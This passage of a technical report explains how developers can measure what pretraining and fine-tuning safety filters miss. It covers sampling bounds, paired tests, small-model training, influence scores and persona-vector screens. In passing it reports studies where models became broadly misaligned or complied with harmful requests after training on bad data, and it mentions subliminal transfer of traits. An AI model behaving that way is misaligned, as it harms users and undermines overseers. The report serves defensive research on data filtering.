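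The risk is probably greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. Developers often have language models rewrite web pages or generate example answers, and Maini and colleagues used such rewriting to make unsafe pages safer to train on. Most experiments in this field test a simple preference in models of modest size, with fine-tuning data that comes entirely from one teacher. Researchers have largely not tested how much would pass to a large model when the teacher's text is a small part of a varied mixture.

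## How can a filter's misses be measured?

Developers often check a filter by reading some of the documents it removed, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic. This measures precision but not recall, because every miss is among the documents the filter passed. A filter meant to remove pages about volcanoes would have perfect precision if it removed one such page and passed a million others.

Recall on a labelled test set, such as the 98% that O'Brien and colleagues reported, applies only to documents like the ones in the set. To measure the misses in a real corpus, someone has to label documents that the filter passed.

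### Reading a random sample

Suppose a filter passed 100 million documents, and a reviewer reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no target content. If a share p of the passed documents is on target, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The bound is about 3 divided by the sample size, here 0.1%. In 100 million documents, 0.1% is 100,000 misses. If the reviewer does find target documents, the bound rises:

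| Target documents found in 3,000 | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on misses in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 158,000 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 258,000 |

The recall a reviewer can infer from a clean sample depends on how many target documents the filter removed. If it removed 400,000 and missed at most 100,000, its recall is at least 80%. To show a recall of at least 99%, the reviewer would need a clean sample of about 74,000 documents.

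The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every target document. If the reviewer recognises only 79%, as GPT-4o did in the test by Mendu and colleagues, the bound from a clean sample rises from 0.10% to 0.13%. A language model that wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000 would also raise about three false alarms in this sample, so a person should check whatever it flags.

### Where to look for rare misses

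Reviewers can find misses sooner by reading more documents that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million passed documents are in this group and 1% of them are misses, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. A random sample of 3,000 passed documents then has a 72% chance of containing no misses. If reviewers instead take 1,500 documents from each group, the near-threshold half should contain about 15 misses.

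The reviewer has to weight the groups by size to estimate the total:

estimated misses = Σ N × k / n

Here N is the number of documents in a group, n is the number read and k is the number found on target. If 15 are found near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 10,000 misses. But with no misses in a sample of 1,500 from the other 99 million documents, there could still be up to about 198,000 misses among them. That is about twice the limit from a random sample of 3,000 with no misses. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to collect examples for retraining a classifier, but it weakens the worst-case guarantee.

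It also overlooks documents that the filter scored as clearly harmless. The reworded volcano paragraph had no keyword matches, so a reviewer who read only documents with one match, just under the limit of two, would never find it. With a two-stage filter, the reviewer should take one sample from the documents that the keyword stage never flagged and another from those that the classifier cleared.

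Another option is to group documents by similarity, which doesn't depend on the filter's score. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, developed a method of this kind for quality filtering:

1. A clustering program compares the documents' embeddings and repeatedly merges similar documents and groups into a tree.
2. Starting with the whole corpus, a language model judges a random sample from the group.
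3. If nearly all the sampled documents are good, the program keeps the whole group. If nearly all are bad, it discards the group.
4. If the sample is mixed, the program repeats the test on each subgroup.

The method saves judgments on uniform groups. If it ends with K groups after judging N documents from each group it tests, the following margin holds for the average quality of the kept and discarded sets, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

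margin = √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

With 1,000 groups, 1,000 judgments per group and δ at 0.05, the margin is 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable for quality filtering, but it is far too wide for measuring a miss rate of 0.1%. For a group whose sample contained no misses, a formula for rare events would give a bound of about 1%, still ten times that rate.

For an audit, the tree is probably more useful for choosing which documents to read. Where the filter removed most of a group, the few documents it passed are worth checking for reworded sensitive content. This search can still miss a single target page in a group of harmless ones, or a short sensitive passage in a long travel diary. It also depends on the embedding model, since an English one may not group translations with their originals.

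### One text in several wordings

Even a large sample may contain too few misses to show what they have in common. Developers can use paired tests to look for patterns directly. They write several versions of a text, in different wordings, genres and languages, and check whether the filter scores them alike. They also write texts that share vocabulary with the target content but aren't examples of it.

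The precedent for measuring a filter's misses is *HateCheck* (2020), a test of hate speech detectors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups. Eighteen groups express hatred in different ways, such as through a question, a negation or a misspelling. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, for example by changing "hate" to "love".

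The researchers tested two classifiers built on the language model BERT and two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of correct labels in four of the groups.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT classifiers | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement of hatred | Hateful | 88.6% and 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
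| Hateful sentence with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9% and 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Hateful statement that the writer negates | Harmless | 12.8% and 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful statement | Harmless | 26.6% and 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught nearly all the explicit statements but also flagged most of the sentences rejecting or criticising them. SiftNinja labelled most of the harmless sentences correctly, but mainly because it flagged so few sentences. A developer therefore has to compare a filter's results on the harmful and harmless sentences in each contrast.

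*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages, with 27 groups in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It left out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalents. The spelling tests also had to be adapted for Arabic and Mandarin.

The closest recent equivalent is Pinneri and Louizos's 2025 test of guard models on machine-written paraphrases. Machine-written paraphrases can cover far more texts than handwritten ones, while HateCheck's named groups show which kind of wording causes errors. A developer could combine the two to test a training filter. For example, the test could include the volcano explanation as a textbook paragraph, a forum answer, a dialogue and a Spanish translation, and, for contrast, a video game review that mentions lava.

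Small error rates add up across versions. A filter that catches each of six versions 90% of the time will catch all six only 53% of the time, if its errors are independent. A paired test covers only the wordings someone thought to include, and it can't show how common each one is in the corpus. Results from short texts may also not carry over to web pages, and the HateCheck cases average fewer than nine words.

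### Training small models

A count of a filter's misses doesn't show how much the model learned from them. Neither does the filter's accuracy on labelled documents, as Anthropic found with its second-stage classifier. Developers can measure the effect of the misses with relatively little compute by training small models on differently filtered data.

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one measures the effect of the documents the filter removed. To measure the effect of the documents it missed, the developer needs a third model, trained with a stricter filter. If this model does clearly worse on the target subject than the one trained with the original filter, the original filter probably missed documents that taught the model about the subject. If the two do equally well, the missed documents may be harmless, or both filters may have missed the same ones.

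Measuring small effects requires repeated training runs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduced noise by averaging each model's scores over its last ten checkpoints (copies saved during training). This smooths out fluctuations within a run, but separate runs can still differ by chance. In a fine-tuning study, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for each filter, with different starting values and data orders. Twelve pretraining runs would take much more compute, even with small models.

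Small models tend to score near chance on difficult multiple-choice tests, so a more sensitive measure is how well each model predicts held-out texts on the target subject. The developer should choose those texts independently of the filter, because texts chosen with it would leave out the same kinds of material it misses.

### Estimating the influence of single documents

Retraining once for every document would show which ones matter, but it is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Let φ be a measure of some behaviour, such as the score the model gives to correct answers about volcanoes. The influence of document z is

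influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) lists how the model's prediction error on z changes with each weight, and ∇φ does the same for the behaviour. H describes how the slope of the overall training error changes with the weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by −H⁻¹ gives the change in weights that would result if z counted slightly more in training.

Suppose a model has two weights and H makes no difference. If ∇L(z) is (−1, 0), training on z increases the first weight. If ∇φ is (2, 1), that increase strengthens the behaviour, and the influence is 2. A developer could calculate this score for the documents the filter passed and read the highest-scoring ones first. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest a similar use as future work, to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to hazardous capabilities.

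Paulo and colleagues tested influence scores on models that misbehaved broadly after training on bad advice. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated most harmful had no significant effect.

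The researchers also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard had a 99.98% chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one, compared with 91.71% for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence worked at least as well when the team retrained the model. The bad examples evidently differed in how much they affected the model, which a harm label didn't capture.

The scores have limits as an audit tool. They worked best on the model that produced them, so a small model's scores may be a poor guide for a large one. Models trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned, so those examples were not harmless. The developer also has to know which behaviour to measure.

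Computing time is another obstacle. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed the method at 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the calculation of H⁻¹. At that speed, a billion examples would take about 37 years on the same hardware, so a developer would first have to choose a small group of suspicious documents.

### Persona vectors as a data screen

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a less expensive screen in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Software can find the direction from a written description of the trait. The screen then compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

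projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here v is the persona vector and a is the model's internal activity for each answer. If the training answer scores 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer scores 0.5, the difference is 2.5, so training on that answer should push the model towards flattery. The average difference over a dataset predicts how far the trait will shift, and ranking samples by their difference shows which to inspect. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the original study found strong correlations between these scores and the changes after training.

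The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the screen also catches samples that language-model filters miss. Xiao and Aranguri found a similar advantage with a related method. They studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

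The researchers found the direction in the model's activity that matched this behaviour and ranked the training pairs by how closely they aligned with it. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Removing pairs ranked by a language-model judge was less effective. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activity-based method and $500 with the judge.

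*DataShield* (2026) used a similar score for compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring samples of ordinary instruction data made two chat models much more likely to comply, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring preserved their safety. To save computation, the method compares the training answer with the end of the prompt instead of generating the model's own answer.

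Persona vectors are less reliable when the training data covers a subject far from the trait. Kowal and colleagues found that projections worked well on bad medical advice but much less well on flawed mathematics answers, where the simplest version, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely. That version did better on a set of real conversations. Training on the 5% it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the whole set, and lowered a malice score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

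Simply asking a language model to predict a dataset's effects works poorly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models whether fine-tuning on a dataset would make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that combined a model's reading of the data with results from earlier training runs scored 0.80.

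The researchers used that system to filter ordinary chat data. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misbehaviour, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Reading the text also can't reveal a trait passed on through subliminal learning if it contains no sign of the trait. A screen based on a model's internal activity might detect the trait, but only if the developer chose the right one to look for.

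### When more computation reverses the result

A test with small models can also favour a filter that would harm a larger model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard quality filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes through the data.

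With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text stayed behind those trained with four of the five filters, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on unfiltered text than with any of the filters. A filtered dataset is smaller, so a long training run repeats the same text more often and gains less from each pass. The researchers suggest that larger models can also learn from poor text without it interfering with what they learn from the rest.

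These models even learned from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. At 330 million parameters, the results eventually improved when the researchers added shuffled text, even in amounts up to several times that of the ordinary text. Shuffling destroys the sentences, but related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document.

The larger the corpus, the more computation this reversal takes. At a billion parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text overtook the one trained with one of the stricter filters after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that for a corpus of 240 trillion tokens, the reversal would take about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection extrapolates from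 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

The study measured general language prediction and ordinary benchmarks, which a quality filter is supposed to improve. A safety filter is supposed to make the model worse at one subject, so the finding that large models learn more from unfiltered text is not evidence against safety filters. Two other studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Maiwald and colleagues, found that removing target data had a larger effect in bigger models. The study also does not show that enough computation makes harmful training data safe. Mohri and colleagues expect that repeated false statements would still teach a model falsehoods, and they found few such statements in a small search of Common Crawl.

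Two of the findings probably do apply to safety filters. Harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake may become more valuable as training computation grows, so low precision could hurt the model more than a small trial suggests. The documents the filter misses could also matter more, because if a large model can learn from shuffled words, it can probably learn something from a badly scanned or clumsily translated page that a small model could barely use. Developers who rely on trial training should therefore use several model sizes and check whether the effect of the misses grows with model size.
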